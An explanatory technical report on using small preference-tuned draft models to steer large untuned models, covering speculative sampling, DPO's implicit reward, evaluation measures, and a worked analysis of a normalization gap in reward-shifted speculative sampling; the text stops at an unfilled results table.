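# Preference-Tuned Draft Models as Proxies for an Aligned Large Model: Likelihood, Implicit Reward and Gold Reward

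## What is a preference-tuned draft model, and which numbers are used to judge it?

A preference-tuned draft model is a small language model trained on human judgments about which of two responses is better. It runs alongside a much larger target model, which gets no preference training, and steers what that model writes. The pair is meant to produce roughly the text the target model would have produced after preference training.

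*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines two older techniques. Speculative sampling, from 2022, makes large models generate text faster. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains a model on human preferences with relatively little compute. The paper also compares several candidate draft models by likelihood, implicit reward accuracy and gold reward, and the three measures rank the candidates differently. Understanding how the rankings can differ requires defining each measure, and most of the definitions follow directly from the mathematics of the two techniques.

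### How a language model assigns probability to a response

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

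The same machinery gives a probability for a response that somebody else wrote. The software feeds in the prompt and the response, reads off the probability of each actual token given everything before it, and multiplies. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the probability of a whole response as exactly this product:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

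Such products quickly become tiny, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A response of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.37, has a log-probability of about −40, which corresponds to a chance of roughly four in a billion billion. This is a typical value for an ordinary response. Each further token can only lower the total, so long responses have low log-probabilities regardless of quality.

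### Speculative sampling

Large models are slow because the hardware has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Scoring a handful of existing tokens therefore takes about as long as generating one new token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) built a method on this fact in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind independently developed the same idea in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. The DeepMind team's target model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and took 14.1 milliseconds per token, while their draft model had 4 billion parameters and took 1.8 milliseconds.

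One round goes like this:

1. The draft model generates K tokens, one after another, and the software keeps the probabilities it gave them.
2. The target model runs once over the text plus all K drafted tokens. This single run yields the target's own next-token distribution at every drafted position and at the one after.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, target probability / draft probability).
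4. At the first rejection it throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token. It subtracts the draft's probabilities from the target's, sets negative results to zero, rescales what remains so that it adds up to one, and draws from that.
5. If all K tokens pass, it draws one extra token from the target's distribution.

A round thus yields at least one token and at most K + 1.

An example shows why the replacement step matters. The target gives the three tokens in a vocabulary, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draft gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The draft produces A too often, so the software keeps A only 0.5/0.7 of the time, about 71%, and always keeps B and C. Of all draws, 50% end as an accepted A, 20% as an accepted B, 10% as an accepted C, and 20% in rejection. Each rejected token is replaced by one drawn in proportion to target minus draft, with negatives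 set to zero. This difference is 0 for A and 0.1 for both B and C, so the replacement is B or C with equal chance. That adds 10 percentage points to each, and the totals become 50%, 30% and 20%, which match the target's distribution.

This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. Acceptance contributes min(target, draft) to the probability of any given token, and the replacement step contributes target − min(target, draft), so the sum is the target probability whatever the draft was. *LoopSpec* (2026), a recent extension of the method, also relies on exactness holding for any valid proposal distribution. Leviathan and colleagues tested a very simple draft, a lookup table of which word tends to follow which. On English–German translation, the target accepted about a fifth of the table's guesses, the output distribution stayed the same, and generation still sped up by a factor of 1.25.

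The method is exact only up to hardware rounding, which differs slightly between the two ways of running the target. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, the documentation for an open-source system that serves language models, describes the method as lossless "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics" and warns that outputs can also vary with batch size. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind checked the practical effect on a coding benchmark, where Chinchilla solved 45.1% of problems alone and 47.0% with the draft model. Some engineers also loosen the acceptance rule on purpose to gain speed. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) covers these lossy variants, which sample from a distribution other than the target's, so the guarantees above do not apply to them.

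The draft model determines the speed of generation. The acceptance rate, the share of drafted tokens that pass the check, equals the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum over all tokens of the smaller of the two probabilities. In the example it is 0.8. *LK Losses* (2026), a paper on training drafts to maximize this rate, notes that it peaks when the draft's distribution equals the target's. Leviathan and colleagues showed that if every token has the same independent chance a of acceptance, a round with K drafted tokens yields (1 − a^(K+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. With a = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, that is 3.69 tokens for one run of the large model. A bigger draft usually gets more tokens accepted but takes longer to run, so it can give a smaller speedup. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test at temperature zero, an 800-million-parameter draft had an acceptance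 rate of 0.82 and a speedup of 1.7, while a 77-million-parameter draft had a rate of 0.75 and a speedup of 3.4.

Training the draft model on human preferences does not improve the text that standard speculative sampling produces, because the check removes every difference between draft and target, including the preferences. It only makes generation slower. Li and colleagues measured this with OPT, an older family of open models. After preference tuning, the acceptance rate fell from 0.33 to 0.08 with a 125-million-parameter draft and a 6.7-billion-parameter target, and from 0.42 to 0.13 with 350 million and 13 billion parameters. By the formula above, even an endlessly long draft would then yield about 1.1 tokens per run of the target in either case, which is barely faster than using no draft.

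One result in the same paper fits this account poorly. An exact sampler should give the same average score with or without a draft model. When Li and colleagues had a separate model score the responses, however, the 6.7-billion-parameter target averaged 3.21 on its own but 2.00 under standard speculative sampling, while the 13-billion-parameter target rose from 3.13 to 3.85. These are single runs, so the gaps come either from noise or from an implementation that departs from the theory. Either would be a reason not to rely on small differences in those scores.

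To preserve the draft's preferences through the check, Li and colleagues changed the acceptance rule and the replacement distribution so that they compare the target's probabilities with those of the draft model as it was before preference tuning.

The word "aligned" causes some confusion because most papers on speculative sampling use it for a draft that imitates its target. *Direct Alignment of Draft Model for Speculative Decoding with Chat-Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2024) trained a 115-million-parameter draft on the responses of Llama 2 Chat 7B solely for speed, and made generation up to 2.4 times faster. Such a draft imitates its target less well after fine-tuning changes the target, a problem that *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) addresses. Preference tuning instead changes the draft while the target stays fixed,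 and the draft is useful because of the resulting difference between them.

### What preference tuning aims at

The usual way to state the goal of preference tuning is as a trade-off. A reward function r(x, y) scores how good response y is for prompt x. The tuned model should earn a high average reward on the responses it generates, without drifting too far from the model it started as, the reference model. KL divergence measures the drift: it is the average, over the tuned model's own responses, of log tuned(y | x) − log ref(y | x). Tuning then looks for the model that maximizes

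average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it learned from, and because without it a model can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

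aligned(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and this distribution. Z(x) does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the tuned model matches this distribution exactly.

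Suppose only two responses exist, a dull one with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a good one with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. The good response's probability rises to about 0.40 with β = 1 and to 0.9998 with β = 0.1, so the same reward has a much larger effect when β is small.

When applied to the large model, the formula defines the aligned target, which is the distribution a preference-tuned draft is supposed to help reach. Nobody can compute this distribution directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Li and colleagues mostly write the optimum without Z(x), which gives unnormalized weights rather than probabilities.

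### DPO and the implicit reward

The older route to this optimum, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to human comparisons and then trains the language model against it, sampling fresh responses all the while. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both stages by running the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β × log [aligned(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

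The awkward term with Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. And human comparisons, under the standard Bradley–Terry model, depend only on differences in reward: the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from four log-probabilities:

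DPO loss = −log σ( β log [tuned(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − β log [tuned(rejected) / ref(rejected)] )

Training adjusts the tuned model to lower the average of this loss over a dataset of pairs. Each step raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

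The difference log tuned(y | x) − log ref(y | x), which appears inside the loss, is also used on its own. It is called the preference shift, and it measures how much tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of a response. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward. If the tuned model were the exact optimum, its implicit reward would equal the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and would rank the responses to each prompt perfectly. Real models are trained for a limited number of steps on limited data and do not reach that optimum, so their implicit reward is an estimate of unknown quality.

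The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the preference shift is also a sum over tokens. Because each token has its own shift, the shifts from a small model can guide a large model while it is still generating the text.

### Why tune only the small model

The main reason to tune the draft instead of the target is cost. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the hardware must hold gradients and optimizer state as well as the weights, and DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities. Li and colleagues paired targets of 6.7, 8 and 13 billion parameters with drafts of 125, 500 and 350 million, respectively, so the drafts were 16 to 54 times smaller. They trained each draft for at most one pass over the data with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), here imitation of the chosen responses, and at most one more with DPO. A single 48-gigabyte NVIDIA L40S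 GPU was enough for every experiment.

Best-of-N is the simplest alternative that also leaves the large model unchanged. The large model writes N complete responses and a reward model selects the best one, which multiplies the compute for every answer by N for as long as the system is in use. A tuned draft moves most of the extra compute into one short training run.

A draft model needs the same tokenizer as its target, as Goel and colleagues point out, with the same vocabulary or a subset of it, and many model families have no member small enough. A team that already runs one of the newer drafters also cannot simply reuse it, because a preference-tuned draft of the kind Li and colleagues used is a separate language model with its own reference model. The five drafting methods for which vLLM (2026) published measurements in August differ mainly in how the draft component receives information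 from the target model.

It is harder to know whether the tuning worked. The method of Li and colleagues assumes that the draft is the exact optimum for its own reference model and the reward people have in mind. They concede that this is hard to verify, because the true reward is unknown, and that the assumption is sensitive to how the draft is trained. Their pipeline leaves three versions of each draft (pretrained, SFT and DPO), and choosing among them, or among training settings, requires indirect measures.

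### The measures

Some of these measures use responses from an existing dataset. In preference data, the responses come in pairs, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Other measures use text that the model generates itself.

| Measure | Text it uses | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of chosen or rejected responses | Dataset | Average probability or log-probability that the model gives them |
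| Ranking accuracy | Dataset | Share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher probability |
| Implicit reward accuracy | Dataset | Share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward |
| Likelihood of generated responses | Model's own | Average probability that the model gives to its own output |
| Gold reward | Model's own | Average score from a separate evaluator treated as ground truth |
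| Win rate | Model's own | Share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a competitor's |

Likelihood is the least standardized of these numbers. One can report the log-probability of the whole response, the average per token, or that average converted back into a probability. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, lists the average log-probability of chosen and of rejected responses among the numbers logged during training. Li and colleagues report likelihoods between 0.3 and 0.7 and give no formula. Those must be per-token figures of some sort, since whole responses have probabilities with a dozen or more zeros after the decimal point. The likelihood of generated text is calculated from the model's own output but doesn't measure its quality. For example, a model stuck repeating one phrase assigns its own output a very high probability.

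People sometimes confuse ranking accuracy with implicit reward accuracy, which Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs for which the tuned model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy is the share for which the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's is larger in the tuned model than in the reference model. A model can therefore rank a pair correctly without having learned anything from the tuning, or learn a good deal and still rank it wrongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because the tuned model generates text from its own probabilities, not from a ratio of two models, but they don't recommend it as a measure of quality either.

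Response length distorts ranking accuracy because raters tend to choose longer responses, which have lower probabilities. One remedy is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which can change the score substantially. On the same data, Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, scored 42% without this correction and 54% with it. But no one samples text from length-corrected probabilities, so it is unclear what the 54% measures.

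Implicit reward accuracy requires a reference model, which the user chooses. If a model is compared with itself, every preference shift is zero, so every pair is a tie. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, which gives such a model 50%. Hugging Face counts only pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, which gives it 0%. An implicit reward accuracy for an untuned model means little unless the reference model is known. The value of β does not affect this accuracy once training is over, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

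The term "gold reward" covers two different situations. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of movie-review continuations, trained models on those labels, and then scored the models' output with the same classifier, so the evaluator was the ground truth by construction. Li and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama-7B and trained on HH-RLHF, the public set of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness that they used throughout. That evaluator is an imperfect estimate of what people want, treated as the truth for measurement. Its scores also have no natural unit, so a gold reward of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another score from the same evaluator on the same prompts.

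Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's output to a competitor's. It avoids the problem of units, but it depends on the competitor and the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts, their DPO model beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, and a model tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, beat them 57% of the time. The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the result. Human raters preferred the DPO model's summaries to the PPO model's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise, but only 47% when it asked just which was better, which would have made PPO the winner. Human raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, so GPT-4 was not much less consistent than they were.

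### One pair, worked through

For example, the reference model might give the chosen response in a preference pair a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30. After DPO with β = 0.1, the tuned model might give them −44 and −38.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −30 |
| Tuned model | −44 | −38 |
| Preference shift | −4 | −8 |
| Implicit reward | −0.4 | −0.8 |

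The chosen response's implicit reward is 0.4 higher than the rejected one's, so this pair counts as correct for implicit reward accuracy. The DPO loss has also improved, from 0.693 to 0.513. Yet the rejected response is still e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the chosen one, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy. Both responses have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 55 and the rejected one by a factor of about 3,000. According to Hugging Face, this is realistic, as DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

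Under the Bradley–Terry model, an implicit reward margin of 0.4 is exactly right if σ(0.4), or about 60%, of people prefer the chosen response, so this result does not imply that training failed or stopped too early. Chen and colleagues showed more generally that even when a model optimizes the objective perfectly, its odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the share of people who prefer each one. Here the reference model favored the rejected response by 22,000 to 1. Overturning that at β = 0.1 requires a margin above 1.0, which a perfectly optimized model would reach only if more than 73% of people preferred the chosen response.

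These numbers don't show what the tuned model now writes. The two responses together had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the reference model, and tuning made both even less likely, so the model will in all likelihood never produce either. It will produce other responses, which have gained the probability these two lost and among which there have been much larger shifts that the numbers for this pair don't measure. Two draft models could match on every number in the table above while one gives sensible, courteous answers and the other gives rubbish. The only way to tell them apart is to sample responses from each and have someone judge them.

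## Does a small model's preference shift carry over exactly to the large model?

The small model's preference shift carries over exactly for complete responses if that model was tuned perfectly. But generating text one token at a time can only approximate this transfer, and the approximation sometimes pushes the large model in the wrong direction.

### The transferred ratio

For a perfectly tuned draft whose reference model is its SFT checkpoint, the formula for the optimum rearranges to

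tuned draft(y | x) / SFT draft(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z_draft(x)

Anyone who has the two small models can compute the left side, and the right side contains the reward factor that the large model needs. Multiplying the target's probability by the ratio gives

target(y | x) × tuned draft(y | x) / SFT draft(y | x) = target(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z_draft(x)

This is the aligned target apart from the constant Z_draft(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels when the results are rescaled to sum to one. The result holds even if the reward is unknown and the two models differ in every other way.

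In the earlier example of a dull and a good response, perfect tuning with β = 1 moves the draft's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.595 and 0.405, so the ratios of new to old probability are 0.744 and 2.023. Multiplying a target's even odds by these ratios gives weights of 0.372 and 1.011, which rescale to 0.269 and 0.731. Applying the reward directly to the target gives the good response a probability of e/(1 + e), which is also 0.731.

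The same β has to apply to both models. Otherwise, the ratio needs an exponent equal to the β used to tune the draft divided by the β intended for the target. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024), a paper on steering large models with small fine-tuned ones, includes such an exponent. The user sets it before generation, and can therefore adjust the strength of the preferences without retraining.

The difficulty is the rescaling, which requires a sum over every possible response. Three methods get around this in different ways.

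### Emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search

The most direct method applies the ratio to one token at a time. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as emulated fine-tuning. It multiplies the target's probability for each possible next token by the small models' ratio for that token, rescales over the vocabulary, which is small enough to make this practical, and draws a token. In logarithms, this adds the small model's preference shift to the large model's log-probabilities.

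Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small pretrained model gives high probability to his birth year and to two possible cities. The small tuned model gives high probability only to the cities, but doesn't distinguish the correct one. The ratio of their probabilities therefore favors places over years, and the large model, which might otherwise have answered with the year, contributes the knowledge of which city is correct.

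A closely related method, proxy-tuning, does the same arithmetic on the models' raw scores before the softmax. Normally all the models need the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into next-byte predictions, so a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models can steer Llama 3.1 8B.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged and uses the small models to choose among texts the large model has written. The search keeps W partial responses at a time. For each one, the large model writes K continuations of L tokens. The search adds up the small model's preference shift over each extended text, keeps the W texts with the highest totals, and repeats until they are complete. It then returns the complete response with the highest total.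 If W is 1 and L is unlimited, this is best-of-N with the implicit reward as the score.

The search doesn't need Z, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. It also works across vocabularies, since the small models can score the text using their own tokens. But it looks for the highest score instead of sampling from the aligned target. It stays close to the large model only because the large model generates every candidate.

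### How reward-shifted speculative sampling uses the ratio

Reward-shifted speculative sampling, or SSS, is the method of Li and colleagues. The tuned draft proposes tokens and the target checks them as in ordinary speculative sampling, with three changes:

1. The SFT draft also scores the drafted tokens, and the software accepts each one with probability min(1, target probability / SFT draft probability).
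2. After a rejection, each token in the vocabulary gets a weight of tuned draft × (target / SFT draft − 1). The software sets negative weights to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to one, and draws the replacement from them.
3. If all K tokens pass, there is no extra token from the target, because the target's own distribution is no longer the goal.

The tuned draft proposes tokens, but the acceptance rule divides by the SFT draft's probability instead of the tuned draft's, which is its only difference from the standard rule. The tuned draft proposes each token with probability proportional to SFT draft × reward factor. Accepting the token with probability target / SFT draft cancels the SFT draft and leaves target × reward factor, as the aligned target requires. When the target's probability is higher than the SFT draft's, the acceptance probability is capped at 1, and the replacement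 step is meant to make up the shortfall. If the tuned draft and the SFT draft are the same model, the method becomes ordinary speculative sampling.

The choice of denominator also determines what carries over to the large model. Mitchell and colleagues divide chat models by pretrained ones, so their ratio includes everything learned after pretraining, including instruction following. Li and colleagues divide by the SFT checkpoint, so their ratio includes only what the draft learned from DPO.

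Li and colleagues' theorem concerns a draft that satisfies

tuned draft(y | x) = SFT draft(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

According to the theorem, SSS with such a draft generates any response y with exactly the same probability as the aligned target does. The proof follows the one for ordinary speculative sampling, with the aligned target in place of the original target.

### The missing normalizing constant

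The theorem's equation omits Z. The proof also omits it, writing the aligned target as target × exp(r/β). It then calculates the rejection rate by assuming that these products add up to one, which they generally don't.

The following example is this report's own calculation, not the paper's. Each response is a single token, A, B or C, and the reward factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the SFT draft's probabilities by these factors gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.9. Doing the same for the target gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1.5. The table assumes the draft is perfectly tuned and includes Z.

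| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT draft | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward factor | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tuned draft | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
| Target | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Aligned target | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| SSS acceptance probability | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| SSS output | 0.579 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Corrected acceptance probability | 1 | 0.844 | 0.633 |
| Corrected output | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The published rule accepts A in 26.3% of draws, B in 21.1% and C in 21.1%, and rejects the other 31.6%. Only A has a higher probability under the target than under the SFT draft, so every rejected draw is replaced with A. A therefore has a total probability of 57.9% instead of 46.7%. B and C, which have higher rewards than A, both end up less likely than they should be.

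The true ratio of the aligned target to the tuned draft is (target / SFT draft) × (1.9/1.5), but the published rule omits the factor 1.9/1.5. Including that factor in both the acceptance probability and the replacement weights restores the aligned target exactly. In this example, it also raises the share of accepted tokens from 68% to 80%, so the corrected version would be faster.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't help. It doesn't change people's preferences, and the right constant would make the draft's sum equal one, but it would multiply the target's sum by the same factor, giving 1.5/1.9, or about 0.79. The theorem therefore also needs the average reward factor to be the same under the SFT draft and the target.

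The correction doesn't require knowing the reward, because 0.79 is also the sum over the vocabulary of tuned draft × target / SFT draft, and all three distributions are available during generation. The corrected rule divides target / SFT draft by this sum, c, wherever the ratio appears. Mitchell and colleagues' formula already divides by the same sum, so corrected SSS is ordinary speculative sampling with emulated fine-tuning as the distribution to match. Mitchell and colleagues had already built a speculative version in 2023. In it, the small tuned model proposes a block of tokens, the two untuned models score it, and the software checks the proposals against the correctly rescaled probabilities.

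How much the omission matters depends on how far c is from 1. It equals 1 wherever the target and the SFT draft agree, and also wherever preference tuning left the draft's next-token distribution unchanged. When c is below 1, as in the example, SSS rejects too often and produces too many of the tokens that the target favors more than the SFT draft does. When c is above 1, it accepts too often and produces too few of them. In a response about the calories in cauliflower, Mitchell and colleagues found that combining the models made little difference to most tokens and a large difference to a few. However, their models belonged to the same family and were much larger than Li and colleagues' drafts. Li and colleagues measured low acceptance rates even for untuned OPT drafts, which implies a lot of disagreement with the target, so there's little reason to expect c to stay near 1 in their setup.

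No published correction or reply appears to address this point. Li and colleagues compared SSS with two preference-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and SSS had the higher gold reward. They say this is because trained models only approximate the optimum. But a higher reward doesn't show that SSS reaches the aligned target distribution, which balances reward against staying close to the original model rather than maximizing reward alone.

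For imperfectly tuned drafts, they also suggest raising the tuned draft's probability in the replacement weights to a power γ. The theory requires γ = 1, but the 13-billion-parameter OPT target got its best gold reward with γ below 0.5. Changing γ only affects how rejected draws are divided among the tokens that the target favors more than the SFT draft does, so it can't repair the normalization. In the example above there is only one such token, so γ has no effect.

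### What a ratio for one token measures

If the constant were corrected, SSS would match emulated fine-tuning at every token. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that emulated fine-tuning is itself an approximation, because it rescales probabilities after each token instead of once over complete responses.

To see what this changes, consider the ratio for an unfinished response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved a result that, for a perfectly tuned draft, becomes

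tuned draft(start) / SFT draft(start) = average of exp(r/β) over the SFT draft's own completions of that start / Z_draft(x)

The proof works by averaging the ratio for each complete response over the ways the SFT draft might finish. Multiplying each completion's ratio by its SFT probability gives its tuned probability. The tuned probabilities of all completions add up to one, so the average equals the ratio for the start.

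A token's own ratio is therefore the average reward factor after the token divided by the average before it. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed the same relation in reinforcement learning terms, where β times a token's log-ratio is its immediate reward plus the change in value. Value here means the reward expected from that point on, allowing for the KL penalty. The draft's ratios reflect the draft's value, but the aligned target needs the average over the target's completions, and a large model may finish the same sentence much better than a small one.

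An original example shows how much the small model's preference shift can differ from the large model's. Each model answers a math problem by either showing its working or guessing, and starts with even odds of doing either. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so with β = 0.25 the reward factors are e⁴ (54.6) and 1.

| Model and opening | Chance of a correct answer | Average reward factor | Probability of this opening after ideal tuning |
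|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, shows working | 10% | 6.4 | 0.27 |
| Draft, guesses | 30% | 17.1 | 0.73 |
| Target, shows working | 90% | 49.2 | 0.69 |
| Target, guesses | 40% | 22.4 | 0.31 |

The small model makes mistakes in long calculations, so ideal tuning makes it guess more often. The large model calculates well, so ideal tuning would raise its probability of showing its working from 0.50 to 0.69. Applying the small model's ratio to the large model instead lowers that probability to 0.27. Both models start with the same odds, so c is exactly 1 at this token and the correction for SSS has no effect.

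The result depends little on β. With β = 1, the draft's shift gives 0.44 and the aligned target gives 0.60. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 0.25 and 0.69.

With a perfectly tuned draft, the steered target would still answer correctly 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the aligned target, because later tokens have their own ratios and the draft strongly favors the correct answer once the model reaches it. However, preference tuning would have to raise the draft's own accuracy from 20% to 93%, which is hardly plausible for a model that cannot do the calculation. If the draft instead learned which opening tends to do better but not how to recognize a correct answer, the target would be right 54% of the time, worse than the 65% it achieves without steering.

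Ratios for complete responses don't have this problem, because nothing is left to finish. Weak-to-strong search therefore makes its final choice on a sound basis but can discard good candidates earlier. In the example, a search that scored texts right after the opening would keep the guess. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the value they use is "not necessarily achievable by the searched policy". When they varied the number of tokens between scorings, short chunks worked best for making film reviews positive, and chunks of intermediate length worked best for summarization. They suggest that partial scores predict the final result better for the film reviews, which are the simpler task.

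Token ratios should be most reliable where a token is good or bad whichever model writes the rest. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and replaced the correct salary and job level with wrong ones. A DPO-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the wrong tokens distinctly different implicit rewards from the correct ones, while the rewards for the other tokens stayed similar. A wrong salary is an error whatever the size of the model that continues the text, and the same is probably true of an insult. Which method of proof to choose, or whether to attempt a difficult task at all, depends much more on the model's ability.

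*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses a small model's preference shift to guide a tree search. It avoids the disagreement by assuming that, both before and after tuning, the small model's distribution is proportional to the large model's raised to some power α. The small model's implicit reward is then α times the large model's, plus a constant. The assumption is strong because it requires both models to put all possible responses in the same order of likelihood. The paper adds an error term because real models may not satisfy this assumption.

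In principle, the distortion in emulated fine-tuning and corrected SSS can also be removed exactly. The product of the c values for all the tokens in a response measures how much the token-by-token rescaling distorted that response's probability. In the example, the product is 7.7 for responses that show their working and 1.3 for guesses. Multiplying the steered probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 by these products and rescaling gives the correct probabilities, 0.69 and 0.31. A user could generate several responses and pick one with probability proportional to its product, which would approach the aligned target as the number of responses grew. But this requires generating several responses, as best-of-N does, and over a hundred or more tokens the products could vary so widely that a few responses would dominate the selection.

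### Whether the draft reached its own optimum

So far we have assumed that the draft is a perfect optimum for the reward that people have in mind. A real draft falls short for at least two reasons. It may have too few parameters to represent the optimum, and training may not find the best model that it can represent. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) separates these two errors for a related tuning method. It bounds each one for the response pairs in the training data, but a steered model mostly writes text that is not in those pairs.

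The first kind of error can be serious. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for some ordinary language models and simple pass-or-fail rewards, no model that generates one token at a time can match the original model restricted to passing responses. The best model that training can reach "may bear little resemblance" to the ideal one.

DPO can go wrong in this situation even with unlimited, error-free data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards the model can express, and that which match is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In their example, a model starts with three equally likely responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Its single adjustable parameter can make the first response more likely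 only by making the second less likely. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

With β = 1 and no other comparisons in the data, the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. The same shift does more damage when transferred to a better model. If a target gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, steering would lower its chance of producing the best one from 80% to 44%.

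Dividing by β magnifies such errors. If the draft's implicit reward for a response is too high by δ, the target's weight for that response is too high by a factor of exp(δ / β). With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 makes the response about 150 times too likely relative to one that the draft scored correctly.

Normalization errors can be detected during generation because c can be computed at every token, but there is no comparable check on the draft's reward. Any tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so we can't tell from the two drafts' probabilities whether that reward is the right one. A partial test is to ask many people about the same pair of responses and check whether the implicit reward margin matches the share who prefer each one. However, ordinary preference data usually record only one choice per pair, and a draft that passed the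 test on some pairs could still fail on others. Li and colleagues warn that a draft tuned for one task may not perform well on another.

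## How much alignment do small tuned models give large ones in practice?

Steering with a small tuned model usually improves a large untuned one, and helps most when the large model has never learned to follow instructions. The steered model is less reliable for predicting how the large model would behave if it were tuned itself, especially in mathematics and coding. The evidence for reward-shifted speculative sampling (SSS) itself is weak. Gold reward rose for all three targets, but a control that should have stayed level changed by about as much.

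Steering can improve a large model without predicting how that model would behave if it were tuned itself. Scores before and after steering are enough to show improvement. To show prediction, the steered model has to be compared with a tuned version of the large model and match it, including its weaknesses. A steered model that outperforms the tuned one is good for users but predicts the tuned model's behavior poorly.

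### Gold reward and cost of SSS

Li and colleagues tested SSS on HH-RLHF prompts at a temperature of 0.8, with a 128-token limit and one run per model pair. They compared it with the target alone, standard speculative sampling, and three methods in which a separate reward model guides the target. The first, best-of-N, chose among ten responses for Llama-3-8B and five for the OPT models. The second, TreeBoN, writes responses in segments and runs a tree search over them. The third, CARDS, also writes in segments but resamples each one until its reward is high enough.

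| Gold reward (seconds per response) | Llama-3-8B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
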